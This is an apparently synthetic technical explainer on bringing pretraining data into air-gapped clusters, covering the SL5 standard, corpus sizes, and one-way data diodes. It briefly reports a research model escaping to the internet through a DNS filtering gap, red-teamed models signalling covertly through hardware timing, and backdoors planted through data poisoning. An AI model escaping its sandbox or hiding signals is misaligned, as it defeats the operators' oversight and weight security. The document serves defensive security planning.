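# Moving petabyte-scale pretraining corpora into an isolated compute environment

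## Why training data has to cross an isolation boundary

A large language model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents called the corpus. Developers build the corpus mostly from web pages and add source code, books, images and video. Training produces the model's weights, which are files of numbers. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without having paid to train it, so some security specialists want developers to train their most capable models on a cluster with no outside network connection. Because the corpus comes from outside the cluster, someone has to bring it in.

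The cluster and its storage make up the isolated environment, or the inside. Everything else is outside. The isolation boundary separates the two, and only approved transfers cross it.

### Theft and sabotage

A data center that trains frontier models holds weights, proprietary algorithms and training data in one place. For that reason, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats such sites as a distinct class of infrastructure, with nation-states and insiders as the expected attackers. The common measure of defenses comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its researchers mapped 38 attack vectors and defined five security levels, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A developer at the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

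Staff at the task force, a non-profit effort that draws on security engineers from the AI laboratories, wrote the most concrete public description of an isolated training environment, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of the public state of the art. Such an attacker might want to steal the weights, but it might equally want to sabotage the research. Planting the right documents in the training corpus can do the latter by giving the finished model a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a chosen input later triggers. The standard also counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, since it could try to sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves defenses specific to that case to a later version.

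This standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, and is expected to be heavily revised. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and custom chips, so that laboratories could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is at a similar stage, with an initial public draft released in July.

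### What the draft SL5 Standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements as additions to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls, so the rules have labels such as AC-4. Three of these rules concern training data.

Under the boundary rule, SC-7, a laboratory develops, trains and internally deploys its protected models on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any external network. The network may span several buildings or cities if every site meets the same physical standard and encrypted links connect the sites.

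That network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves. Only machines in an enclave may access the weights directly, so training happens there. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Under SC-7(10), hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The cap is meant to be so low that stealing a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. No figure has been set, and the threshold remains an open question because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. The cap assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send out.

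AC-4 governs incoming data. All external data first goes to a staging area, whose storage and computers are physically separate from the internal systems. It stays there until it passes screening for adversarial content, such as poisoned documents. Data that fails remains in quarantine.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues do not name the device that moves approved data from the staging area into the isolated environment, an omission that matters a good deal for petabytes. They reprint NIST's general discussion of AC-4, which mentions hardware that enforces one-way flows, but they also prohibit external network connections outright. An auditor who reads the prohibition strictly might reject even a one-way cable and accept only drives that someone carries in. An engineer would probably argue that a cable with no return path still does everything the air gap is meant to do.

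### How close the laboratories have come

No frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly that it pretrains behind a full air gap. OpenAI has come closest. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that the company had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and that its internal systems denied internet connections by default. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI announced a stricter regime in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now train without the live web and browse a cached copy instead.

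The reason was an incident. A research model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that turns web names into network addresses, and had used it to get online during a training run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, dates this to September 20 and says that OpenAI then stopped its top training work for 11 days. (IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) gives September 2, which does not fit an 11-day pause that ended on October 1.)

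The new regime still falls well short of the SL5 draft. Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible because OpenAI needs some outside links to run and monitor its tests. The rule is also narrower than readers might infer from the headlines. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, it applies to reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. During pretraining, a model reads files that engineers have already prepared and does not browse. Anthropic's comparable step, on October 9, concerned internal evaluations.

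*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that already lets US agencies train NVIDIA's open models on their own data in isolated systems. But those agencies are adapting a finished model, which takes far less data than pretraining a new one.

OpenAI's change shows why isolated systems still need outside data. When the company cut off its models' access to the live web, it had to supply an indexed copy of web pages instead. Pretraining needs the same substitution on a much larger scale, and more than once, because the web changes, developers license new collections, and teams discover gaps in their corpora partway through a project.

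### Weights go out, data comes in

Moving a petabyte-scale corpus into an isolated cluster is mostly compatible with keeping the cluster sealed, because the corpus only has to move in, while a thief has to get data out.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, so its weights take up 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If the hardware limits outbound traffic from the enclave to 1 megabit per second, a thief who captures the entire outbound channel needs about 185 days to copy the weights. Adding a 10-gigabit-per-second link for training data doesn't change that time if the link only carries data inward, but it cuts the time to about 27 minutes if the link also carries data outward at full speed.

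Isolation therefore depends on the return path, and ordinary networking equipment always has one. When two computers exchange a file, the receiver keeps sending short acknowledgments so that the sender knows what to resend. Software on the inside could hide information in those acknowledgments. Even a channel that looks too narrow to matter can carry information out. In the OpenAI incident, the model put questions to an outside chatbot through DNS lookups, which are tiny requests for an address. Constantin reports that OpenAI then tested its new defenses against teams of its strongest models, and that some of them passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware.

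The outbound caps therefore stay meaningful only if the transfer works without any reply. One-way links enforce this in hardware. With shipped drives, the equivalent is to keep each drive inside or destroy it there, because a drive returned to the supplier could carry many terabytes out.

A one-way link protects only secrecy. It can still carry in poisoned documents along with good ones. It could also carry instructions to malicious software already inside, which could then do damage even though it could send nothing back. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks and deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain among the attack routes a developer has to consider. A corpus is part of that supply chain, so AC-4 puts the staging area in its path.

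### The path and the preparation steps

Data on its way to a training run passes through four places:

```
OUTSIDE             STAGING AREA          BOUNDARY            INSIDE
web pages, code, →  storage and        →  one-way link or  →  cluster storage,
images, video       computers that        carried drives      then training
                    hold unchecked data
```

In the SL5 design, the data then crosses one more boundary, from the general internal network into the Weight Enclave, where training happens. The outbound cap applies at this inner boundary.

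Somewhere along the path, the developer also has to turn downloaded web pages into training data. For text, this takes four steps.

Text extraction comes first. A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the main text with formatting tags, scripts, menus and advertisements. An extraction program parses the page, keeps the blocks that probably hold the main content, and discards the rest. It wrongly discards some of the main text and keeps some of the surrounding material, so developers sometimes go back to the raw pages with a better extractor.

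Filtering removes unwanted documents or parts of documents. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, in the wrong language or full of repeated lines. Classifiers, usually small models that score each document, then remove text that looks like spam or falls below a quality threshold. Developers set this threshold by judgment, so two teams with the same crawl can end up with very different amounts of text.

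Deduplication removes copies. To find exact copies, a program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Near-copies, such as one news story on fifty sites with fifty different footers, are harder to find. A common method treats each document as a set of short word sequences and measures the overlap of two sets A and B as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash estimates this ratio from compact signatures, so the program doesn't have to compare full texts. Unlike the other three steps, deduplication can't process each document on its own, because whether a document is a copy depends on what else is in the collection. This makes deduplication awkward when part of the collection is on the other side of an isolation boundary.

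Tokenization converts the surviving text into integers, using a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a sample of the corpus by starting with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. Tokenizing the corpus produces tokenized shards, files that each hold part of the corpus as one long array of integers. A model can train only on text tokenized with the vocabulary it started with.

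Each of these steps can happen on either side of the isolation boundary. A developer could send the raw crawl across and process it inside, or process it outside and send only the finished shards. Both choices satisfy the rule that data must wait in a staging area until it passes screening, but sending the raw crawl means moving far more data.

### How long a transfer takes

The time a link needs to carry a delivery is

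T = V / (B × e)

where V is the volume of data in bits, B is the line rate in bits per second and e is the fraction of the line rate that ends up as goodput, meaning usable and verified file data. A perfect link would have e = 1. Real links lose some capacity to packet headers, some to the extra packets that let a receiver repair losses without asking for a repeat, and some to disks that cannot keep up.

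Most mistakes with this formula are unit errors. Storage vendors count in bytes and network vendors in bits, and a byte is 8 bits. A terabyte (TB) is 10^12 bytes and a petabyte (PB) is 10^15. Some software uses tebibytes (TiB) instead, which are 2^40 bytes each, or about 1.1 TB.

Moving 1 PB (8 × 10^15 bits) over a perfect 10 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) link takes 8 × 10^5 seconds, or 9.3 days. If only 80% of the line rate carries useful data (goodput), the transfer takes 11.6 days. Finishing in one day would require about 93 Gb/s, even on a perfect link.

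The formula covers only the time data takes to cross the boundary. If the computers in the staging area screen data more slowly than the link can carry it, the screening speed determines how long the transfer takes. Since T is proportional to V, a developer who shrinks the petabyte a hundredfold before it reaches the boundary can send it over the same perfect 10 Gb/s link in 2.2 hours.

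## How large a pretraining corpus is at each stage of preparation

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that downloads web pages and distributes them for free. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of its data. Common Crawl publishes the size of its crawls, and a few developers publish how much they kept, so a corpus's size can be tracked from download to tokens.

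### One month of web pages

A new crawl comes out about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB of uncompressed content, according to Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. That is 396 TB, or about 185 KB per page. Common Crawl distributes it in three main forms:

| Files | Contents | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | complete pages, with the server's headers | 84.78 TiB (93 TB) |
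| WAT | metadata, such as headers and links | 13.92 TiB (15 TB) |
| WET | plain text only | 5.84 TiB (6.4 TB) |

"Raw crawl" here means compressed WARC files. The teams whose pipelines appear below all started from these and ran extractors that remove menus and boilerplate better than the one used to make the WET files. The WET files are about a fifteenth the size of the WARC files, so downloading only those would be much easier.

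The August crawl was fairly typical in size. Common Crawl (2026) lists the equivalent of 87 TB of WARC files for February, and *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists the equivalent of 107 TB for that October. The newest crawl, from October 2026, has 2.16 billion pages and 371 TiB of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl. If it compresses as well as August's did, its WARC files total about 96 TB.

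Only 0.7 billion of the URLs in the August crawl were new to Common Crawl. Most of the rest had been crawled before, which is one reason a corpus built from many crawls contains so many duplicate pages.

The whole archive, collected since 2008, now exceeds 10 PiB, or 11.3 PB.

### From 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion

The Allen Institute for AI releases its Olmo models with their training data and an unusually complete account of how it prepared that data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) counts the documents left after each stage, starting from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024.

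| After this step | Documents | Share of the start | Uncompressed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% | |
| Heuristic filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% | |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion | 5.1% | |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 9.8 billion | 3.9% | about 42 TB |
| Substring removal | 9.7 billion | 3.8% | 36.5 TB |

The heuristic filters removed low-quality pages and everything not in English. A developer who wants a multilingual model would therefore keep a good deal more.

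Exact deduplication then removed 67% of what was left, and fuzzy deduplication, which catches near-copies, removed another 23%. The last step cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more out of documents, which removed 14% of the bytes but few whole documents. Working backward from that 14% gives the 42 TB in the table.

The remaining 36.5 TB contain 8.14 trillion tokens, or about 4.5 bytes of text per token. The average remaining document is 3.8 KB, about 2% of the size of the average uncompressed page in the August 2026 crawl.

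Ettinger and colleagues supplemented the web pages with 972 billion tokens from academic PDFs, 137 billion tokens of code from GitHub, and smaller amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text, bringing the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens. The institute's own crawler initially found 238 million PDFs. If they average 1 MB each (an assumption), they total 238 TB, compared with about 4.4 TB for the text extracted from them.

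The model then trained on 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from this pool, with much of the pool left out and other parts repeated. Repetition increased code from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion, and one set of mathematical web pages from 34 billion to 152 billion. For web text, the team let the best documents appear up to seven times.

A developer with an isolated cluster could therefore deliver either the pool or the mix. At four bytes per token, the pool takes up 37 TB and the mix 24 TB. The extra 13 TB seems worth delivering, because a team that has only the finished mix inside the cluster can't revise it without another delivery. Ettinger and colleagues settled their proportions over several rounds, by training many small models on different mixes, and the PDFs arrived well after the other sources.

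### How much raw crawl that took

Ettinger and colleagues report the size of the corpus at the first stage in documents, so its size in bytes has to be estimated separately. The simplest estimate multiplies 104 crawls by 93 TB, the size of the August 2026 crawl, which gives 9.7 PB.

That estimate is probably too high, because older crawls were smaller. Until March 2025, for instance, Common Crawl cut off each page or file at 1 MiB, and the limit is now 5 MiB. A better estimate comes from HPLT, a European academic project that builds multilingual corpora. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7.2 PB archive that combines 57 full Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2025 with 3.3 PB from the Internet Archive. The snapshots therefore took up about 3.9 PB, or 68 TB each, and 104 snapshots of that size would total 7.1 PB.

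Figures from the project's previous release give a slightly lower estimate. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve full crawls of between 29 and 93 TB. Their average size is 62 TB, which would put the total at 6.4 PB.

Using the best guess of 7.1 PB for the crawl's size, the Olmo 3 pipeline reduced the data by a factor of about 195. The lowest and highest size estimates give factors of 175 and 265. These factors understate the reduction because they compare compressed pages with uncompressed text. English text compresses to less than half its size, so a compressed delivery would be more than 400 times smaller than the crawl.

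Extraction accounts for roughly a factor of 15 of this reduction, judging by the August WARC and WET files. Filtering and deduplication account for the remaining factor of about 30. A developer who extracted text outside the isolation boundary and did everything else inside would still have to bring in roughly half a petabyte of compressed text, or somewhat less with a strict extractor.

Even the Allen Institute avoided processing some of the raw data by reusing text that an earlier project, DCLM, had already extracted. It ran the extractor only on the crawls that DCLM had not processed.

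### Other pipelines, and why their sizes differ

Burchell and colleagues report starting with 4.5 PB of crawls, mostly from the Internet Archive. Text extraction reduced this to 62 TB, deduplication to 21 TB and cleaning to 15 TB. The 21 TB and 15 TB figures must refer to compressed files, since the deduplicated text contains 52 trillion characters, which would take up at least 52 TB uncompressed.

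In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports reducing 99 Common Crawl snapshots to 6.4 billion English documents, which contain 3.5 trillion words and take up 9.4 TB. At 2.7 bytes per word, this is probably a compressed size too.

| Web corpus | Raw crawl | Prepared text | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, English | about 7.1 PB | 36.5 TB, uncompressed | 195 |
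| K2-V2, English | about 6.8 PB | 9.4 TB, probably compressed | 720 |
| HPLT v2, 193 languages | 4.5 PB | 15 TB, compressed | 300 |
| HPLT 3.0, almost 200 languages | 7.2 PB | 50 TB, compressed | 144 |

(The raw figures for Olmo 3 and K2-V2 assume 68 TB per crawl.)

All four ratios are in the hundreds, but the largest is five times the smallest. Compression explains part of the difference, and language explains another part. HPLT 3.0 keeps 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English, all of which Olmo 3's filters would discard.

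The size of a corpus also depends on how it is deduplicated. Oepen and colleagues count 18 billion English documents in HPLT 3.0 and 24 billion in FineWeb, a public corpus from the company Hugging Face. Olmo 3 has 9.7 billion. The developers of HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb removed copies of English pages only within each crawl, so a page crawled in ten different months could appear ten times. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute removed copies across all 104 crawls at once. The filters also differ, so deduplication doesn't explain the whole gap, but a developer who doesn't deduplicate across crawls should plan to move about twice as much English text.

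Refreshing a corpus requires moving much less data than the first delivery. Olmo 3's web text averages 0.35 TB per crawl across 104 crawls, compared with 93 TB for one month's raw WARC files. Later crawls would probably add less than that average, since many of their pages repeat earlier ones.

### How many tokens developers train on

Olmo 3 is a small project by industry standards, and larger developers train on several times as many tokens. Those that publish a figure mostly give a token count without a breakdown.

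In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models with downloadable weights against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. Fourteen of the models also came with substantial access to their training code and data. Of the other 27 models, 23 disclosed the size of the training data, but only two gave its composition by language and none gave it by subject. Between successive releases from the same developer, disclosure scores fell in 11 cases and rose in six.

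Some developers give no size. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, each met only one criterion in the audit. That was the criterion for describing training stages, which every model met, so neither model met the one for data size.

The audit leaves out closed models, which are the most likely to be trained behind an isolation boundary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published token counts for their current flagship models. Islam and Zaman cite an earlier study by Xu and Mustafaraj, which found that OpenAI's documentation became more opaque about development across successive GPT models.

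That leaves the open models as a guide. Moonshot's Kimi Team trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The Chinese retailer JD.com reports using 20.7 trillion for a model less than a twentieth the size of Kimi's (*JoyAI-LLM Flash*, 2026). The K2 Team used about 12 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues write that they trained on roughly one-sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3, which implies about 35 trillion for Qwen 3.

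The same text can yield different token counts because each developer builds its own vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers tested. Motif 3's vocabulary has entries that span several words, so it needs fewer tokens for a given text.

The table converts these counts to bytes, using Olmo 3's 4.5 bytes of text per token and four bytes for each stored token.

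| Model | Training tokens | As uncompressed text | As tokenized shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.9 trillion | 27 TB | 24 TB |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 12.3 trillion | 55 TB | 49 TB |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | at least 67 TB | 50 TB |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 70 TB | 62 TB |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026) | 20.7 trillion | 93 TB | 83 TB |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | about 35 trillion, implied | 160 TB | 140 TB |

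Ordinary compression saves more space than tokenizing alone, which saves very little. HPLT 3.0, with 30 trillion tokens of text plus metadata, takes up 50 TB as compressed files, or 1.7 bytes per token.

The 104 crawls yielded only 8 trillion tokens, but models have trained on 20 or 35 trillion. Other languages and looser deduplication could supply much of the difference. Training totals may also count the same document several times. A repeated document needs to be moved into the isolated environment only once, so the number of training tokens can overstate how much data has to be transferred.

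Models also generate a growing share of the corpus. JD.com raised synthetic data to more than 60% of tokens in the middle stage of its training. The K2 Team had a small open model generate questions and answers about its web documents, and the documents and generated text together came to 950 billion words. A developer could generate synthetic data inside the isolated environment if it had already brought in the source documents and a model, and that data would then never cross the boundary.

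### Images, audio and video

Everything so far concerns text, which shrinks so far because it makes up a small part of a web page. Media files are different.

Burchell and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much media a broad crawl picks up. Their extracted text was 75 times smaller than the original crawls and 15 times smaller than the HTML, so the HTML came to about a fifth of the 4.5 PB. Selecting and repacking the HTML eliminated the other 3.6 PB. Better compression may explain some of that reduction, but much of it was probably media. Most of the data came from the Internet Archive, whose crawls include a lot of multimedia and yielded four to eight times less text for their size than Common Crawl's. A developer building a text corpus can discard the media, but one that wants to train on images and video has to keep much of it.

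At 150 words a minute, the transcript of a one-hour lecture has 9,000 words and takes up about 54 KB. A recording of the voice at 64 kilobits per second takes up 29 MB, more than 500 times as much. Video at 2 megabits per second takes up 900 MB, nearly 17,000 times as much as the transcript.

Preparation shrinks these files less. JPEG images and modern video formats are already compressed, so compressing them again saves almost no space. A developer can discard whole items, as with text, but the rest stay large unless the developer also lowers their quality. Sampling one frame per second from a video and storing each frame as a 50 KB image still produces 180 MB per hour. That is only a fivefold saving on the lecture, because a video file mostly stores the changes between frames, while separate images each store the full picture.

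The developer can make text smaller by tokenizing it before sending it to the cluster, but it usually cannot convert images to a smaller form in the same way. A model such as the one in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) contains a vision encoder, a network that turns the pixels of images and video frames into vectors for the rest of the model. If training adjusts the encoder, vectors computed beforehand no longer match it, so the developer has to send the pixels themselves.

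Storing images as vectors wouldn't save space anyway. If an encoder divides an image into 1,000 patches and describes each with 1,000 two-byte numbers, the result takes up 2 MB, ten times the size of a 200 KB JPEG.

Byte counts for the media that frontier models train on are hard to find, so the reference figure here assumes 5 billion images at 200 KB each (1 PB), 2 million hours of video at 2 megabits per second (1.8 PB) and 5 million hours of audio at 64 kilobits per second (0.14 PB). The total is about 3 PB, close to the 3.6 PB that Burchell and colleagues left behind. The video assumption affects the total most. At 5 megabits per second, the same hours of video would add 2.7 PB.

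### Three reference payloads

Later sections compare transfer methods using the three fixed quantities below, which cover the range. The first two come from different corpora. The raw crawl is about 60 times the size of the tokenized text. This ratio is lower than Olmo 3's 195 because a corpus of 40 trillion tokens would draw on many sources besides those 104 crawls.

The figure of 40 trillion tokens is a round number chosen to be slightly above the one implied for Qwen 3. No developer discussed here reports it, and it would be too low if the closed laboratories have used many more tokens. Even 100 trillion tokens of text would take up 400 TB, less than a seventh of the multimodal set.

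| Payload | Contents | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | compressed WARC files from 104 monthly crawls | 10 PB | August 2026 size, rounded up; the actual crawls to 2024 were probably nearer 7 PB |
| Tokenized text | 40 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each | 160 TB | round assumption, above the largest count disclosed or implied |
| Multimodal set | 5 billion images, 2 million hours of video, 5 million hours of audio | 3 PB | assumed quantities and bit rates |

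## How one-way network links carry bulk data

A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection whose receiving end physically cannot transmit. Most designs use optical fiber, with a light source on the outside end, a light sensor on the inside end and no second fiber for replies. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025) describes a receiving module that can detect light but not emit it, and runs no software or firmware. An attacker who controlled every computer inside still couldn't make the module send a signal back. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic is weaker because it enforces the rule in software, which an attacker may be able to change.

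The hardware can be inexpensive. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a 1 Gb/s diode for about $70 from two fiber converters, an optical splitter and electrical tape, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The software is harder to get right, because ordinary file transfer depends on replies.

### What disappears with the return path

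Most file transfers use a protocol called TCP. The receiver acknowledges packets and reports how much buffer space it has left, so the sender can slow down when the receiver falls behind (flow control). At the end, TCP confirms to both sides that the transfer is complete.

A data diode carries traffic in only one direction, so the sender has to use a protocol such as UDP, which doesn't require replies. Dillon (2026), in *Data Diodes and Store-and-Forward*, points out that the sending system can't find out whether the data arrived, whether the far side has failed, when it recovered or where resending should begin. An operator could transmit a corpus for a week without learning that the receiving server was switched off.

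Some devices allow a few replies. *Transferring data into a partially isolated system* (Pukšta, 2025) describes one called the Network Pump, which passes acknowledgments back after semi-random delays. The delays make it harder to hide information in the timing of the acknowledgments but don't make it impossible, so a developer protecting model weights has good reason to accept no replies.

### One file's path through lidi

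ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, publishes lidi, an open-source program that copies files and data streams over one-way links. It is a useful example because its settings are public and Story and den Besten tested it independently. With the default settings of version 2.1.0, a file crosses the boundary in seven steps.

1. **Sending proxy.** A file server in the staging area opens an ordinary TCP connection to a second server, the sending proxy, which sits next to the diode. The proxy acknowledges the data as any TCP receiver would. Those acknowledgments mean only that the proxy has the data.
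2. **Slicing.** The proxy cuts the data into blocks of 734,928 bytes and the blocks into packets. A standard network packet is 1,500 bytes, of which 36 are headers, so each packet carries 1,464 bytes of the file and a block fills exactly 502 packets.
3. **Repair packets.** The proxy computes extra packets equal to 2% of the block. That adds 10 packets, for a total of 512.
4. **Optical hop.** The proxy sends the packets through the fiber as UDP traffic.
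5. **Receiving buffer.** The network card of the receiving server places arriving packets in a small ring of memory slots. The operating system's kernel moves them to a larger buffer, and lidi reads them from there. If the buffer is full when a packet arrives, the kernel throws the packet away.
6. **Decoding.** The receiver collects the packets of each block and uses the repair packets to rebuild any that are missing. The network stack has already dropped packets with a wrong checksum, as Debian's manual for a similar program notes, so the decoder has to fill gaps but seldom has to correct errors.
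7. **Writing to disk.** The receiver passes the rebuilt stream to a file program, which recreates each file under its original name and writes it to storage. Another program can then check the file's hash.

Commercial products use much the same design. For instance, Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* describes a proxy computer on each side of the diode.

A file-transfer program can send many files over one TCP connection, which lidi treats as a session. According to crabedefrance's *Session*, part of the documentation for a modified version of lidi, if one block can't be repaired, the receiver discards everything after it in that session. If a petabyte is sent as one session, a bad block near the beginning could therefore cause almost all of the data to be lost. Sending each 1 GB file in its own session limits the loss from that block to 1 GB.

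The sender also emits a heartbeat message every five seconds, according to ANSSI's *Command line parameters*, and the receiver logs a warning after ten seconds without one. The warning alerts staff inside to a dead link, but they must themselves tell the people outside.

### How repair packets work

Adding repair packets in advance is called forward error correction. Suppose a block had only three packets, A, B and C, and the sender added a fourth containing A + B + C. A receiver that lost B could subtract A and C from the sum to recover it. The same repair packet would work if A or C were lost instead, so the sender doesn't need to know which packet the receiver will lose.

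RaptorQ, the code that lidi uses, extends this idea to hundreds or thousands of packets. Each repair packet is a different mixture of the originals, and the encoder can generate as many as the operator wants. In effect, the K original packets in a block are K unknowns, and each packet that arrives is one equation. *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery* (Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues, 2011) specifies the code so that the receiver can usually rebuild the block from any K packets, original or repair.

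Occasionally, two of the equations turn out to carry the same information, and the receiver needs an extra packet. Qualcomm's *RaptorQ Technical Overview* puts the chance of success above 99% with exactly K packets, above 99.99% with one more and above 99.9999% with two more. (Qualcomm holds many patents on RaptorQ, which a company planning to use lidi would need to look into.)

### Expected losses for 1 PB

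Whether a few repair packets are enough for a petabyte depends on how many packets go missing and on whether they go missing together. The simplest case assumes that each packet has the same small chance p of disappearing, regardless of what happens to its neighbors. A block with K data packets and r repair packets is then beyond repair if more than r of the K + r packets disappear:

P(block lost) = Σ C(K + r, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(K + r − k), summed over k from r + 1 to K + r

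Suppose each block holds 512 data packets of 1,500 bytes, or 768,000 bytes in total, ignoring headers. One petabyte is then 1.3 billion blocks, or 670 billion packets. If p is 1 in 10,000, about 67 million of those packets are lost.

| Repair packets per block | Extra data sent | Blocks lost per petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 million |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.7 million |
| 2 | 0.4% | 28,000 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 360 |
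| 4 | 0.8% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.03 |

Each extra repair packet reduces the losses by a factor of 40 to 120, so 1% extra data cuts the expected number of lost blocks from 65 million to well below one. RaptorQ occasionally needs an extra packet, which raises the last figure slightly. If every spare packet cuts decoding failures a hundredfold, as seems likely based on Qualcomm's numbers, the expected loss with five repair packets is up to about 0.16 blocks. A sixth repair packet lowers that to about 0.002.

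A loss rate of 1 in 10,000 is also pessimistic for a short fiber. Story and den Besten traced a loss of only about one packet in 50 million to the network hardware or the lower levels of the operating system. If those were the only losses and they were independent, one repair packet per block would nearly always be enough.

### Why the receiver loses packets in bursts

Both of those conditions fail in practice. Story and den Besten sent 1 gigabit of random data through their diode 10,000 times for each combination of settings and compared the data sent with the data received. On Linux, their own minimal test program failed in 18,484 of 400,000 transfers. The receiving buffer had overflowed in all but eight of those failures, and overflow accounted for 99.99% of the missing packets.

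Buffer overflow is common because a receiver has little time for each packet. A 1,500-byte packet arrives every 1.2 microseconds at 10 Gb/s and every 0.12 microseconds at 100 Gb/s. If the receiving program pauses to write to disk, or the operating system gives its processor core to another task, packets pile up in the buffer. Linux gives an ordinary program a 213 kB buffer, which fills in 1.7 milliseconds at 1 Gb/s. Once the buffer is full, the kernel discards every packet until the program catches up.

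Packets therefore disappear in runs, which the independence assumption rules out. If packets were lost 57 at a time, the median number lost in the failed lidi transfers that recorded an overflow, the same loss rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 1.2 million runs per petabyte. Nearly every run would make a block with only five repair packets unrecoverable. The expected loss would rise from 0.03 blocks to more than a million, or about 0.9 TB.

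The tests of lidi show the same effect. With the default 2% of repair data, 0.71% of transfers failed. When Story and den Besten raised the repair data to 50%, none of 10,000 transfers failed, although the receiver's buffer overflowed in 93 of them, losing a median of 52 packets per transfer. A petabyte would take 8 million of these transfers, so the default settings would produce about 57,000 failures. Even with 50% repair data, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 2,400 failures per petabyte.

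### Preventing overflow

A properly configured server would probably have lower failure rates than these. Story and den Besten wanted results that would apply to phones and other devices where users can't change system settings, so they tested lidi with the standard 213 kB buffer, which is smaller than a single lidi block. In *Tweaking parameters*, ANSSI recommends a kernel buffer of 97,536,000 bytes, enough for 127 blocks (1,500 × 512 × 127). That is about 460 times larger than the standard buffer and can absorb a 78-millisecond pause at 10 Gb/s. ANSSI also recommends setting the network card's ring to its maximum size.

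A larger buffer makes one-way transfers much more reliable. When Story and den Besten ran their test program at full speed with small packets, 9.85% of transfers succeeded with the standard buffer and 99.99% with an 8.4 MB buffer. On Linux, larger packets helped almost as much because the program had fewer of them to handle. So did giving the receiver a separate thread for writing, which let it read from the network without stopping.

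Limiting the sender's rate does not always make transfers more reliable. A receiver that used one thread for both reading and writing completed 99.6% of transfers at full speed, but only 33% when the sender was limited to 500 Mb/s. Operators therefore need to test a rate limit before they rely on it.

A 10 Gb/s link needs more than one thread at each end. crabedefrance's *Performance and fiability parameters* estimates that a thread on a modern processor can encode and send up to 3 Gb/s, so sending at 10 Gb/s takes about four. On the receiving side, reading packets takes the most processor time. The documentation recommends splitting that work among several threads, reserving processor cores for them so the operating system doesn't interrupt them, and raising the packet size to 9,000 bytes where the network allows it.

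Larger blocks can also make repair packets more useful, because each one can help recover losses anywhere in its block. The RaptorQ standard allows up to 56,403 packets in a block, or about 83 MB at lidi's packet size. With 1% repair data, a block of that size has 564 repair packets and could survive a run of several hundred losses. Decoding it takes more memory, and the repair packets still can't make up for a long stall. Once the buffer is full, a pause of 10 milliseconds at 10 Gb/s loses more than 8,000 packets.

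### Recovering what is still missing

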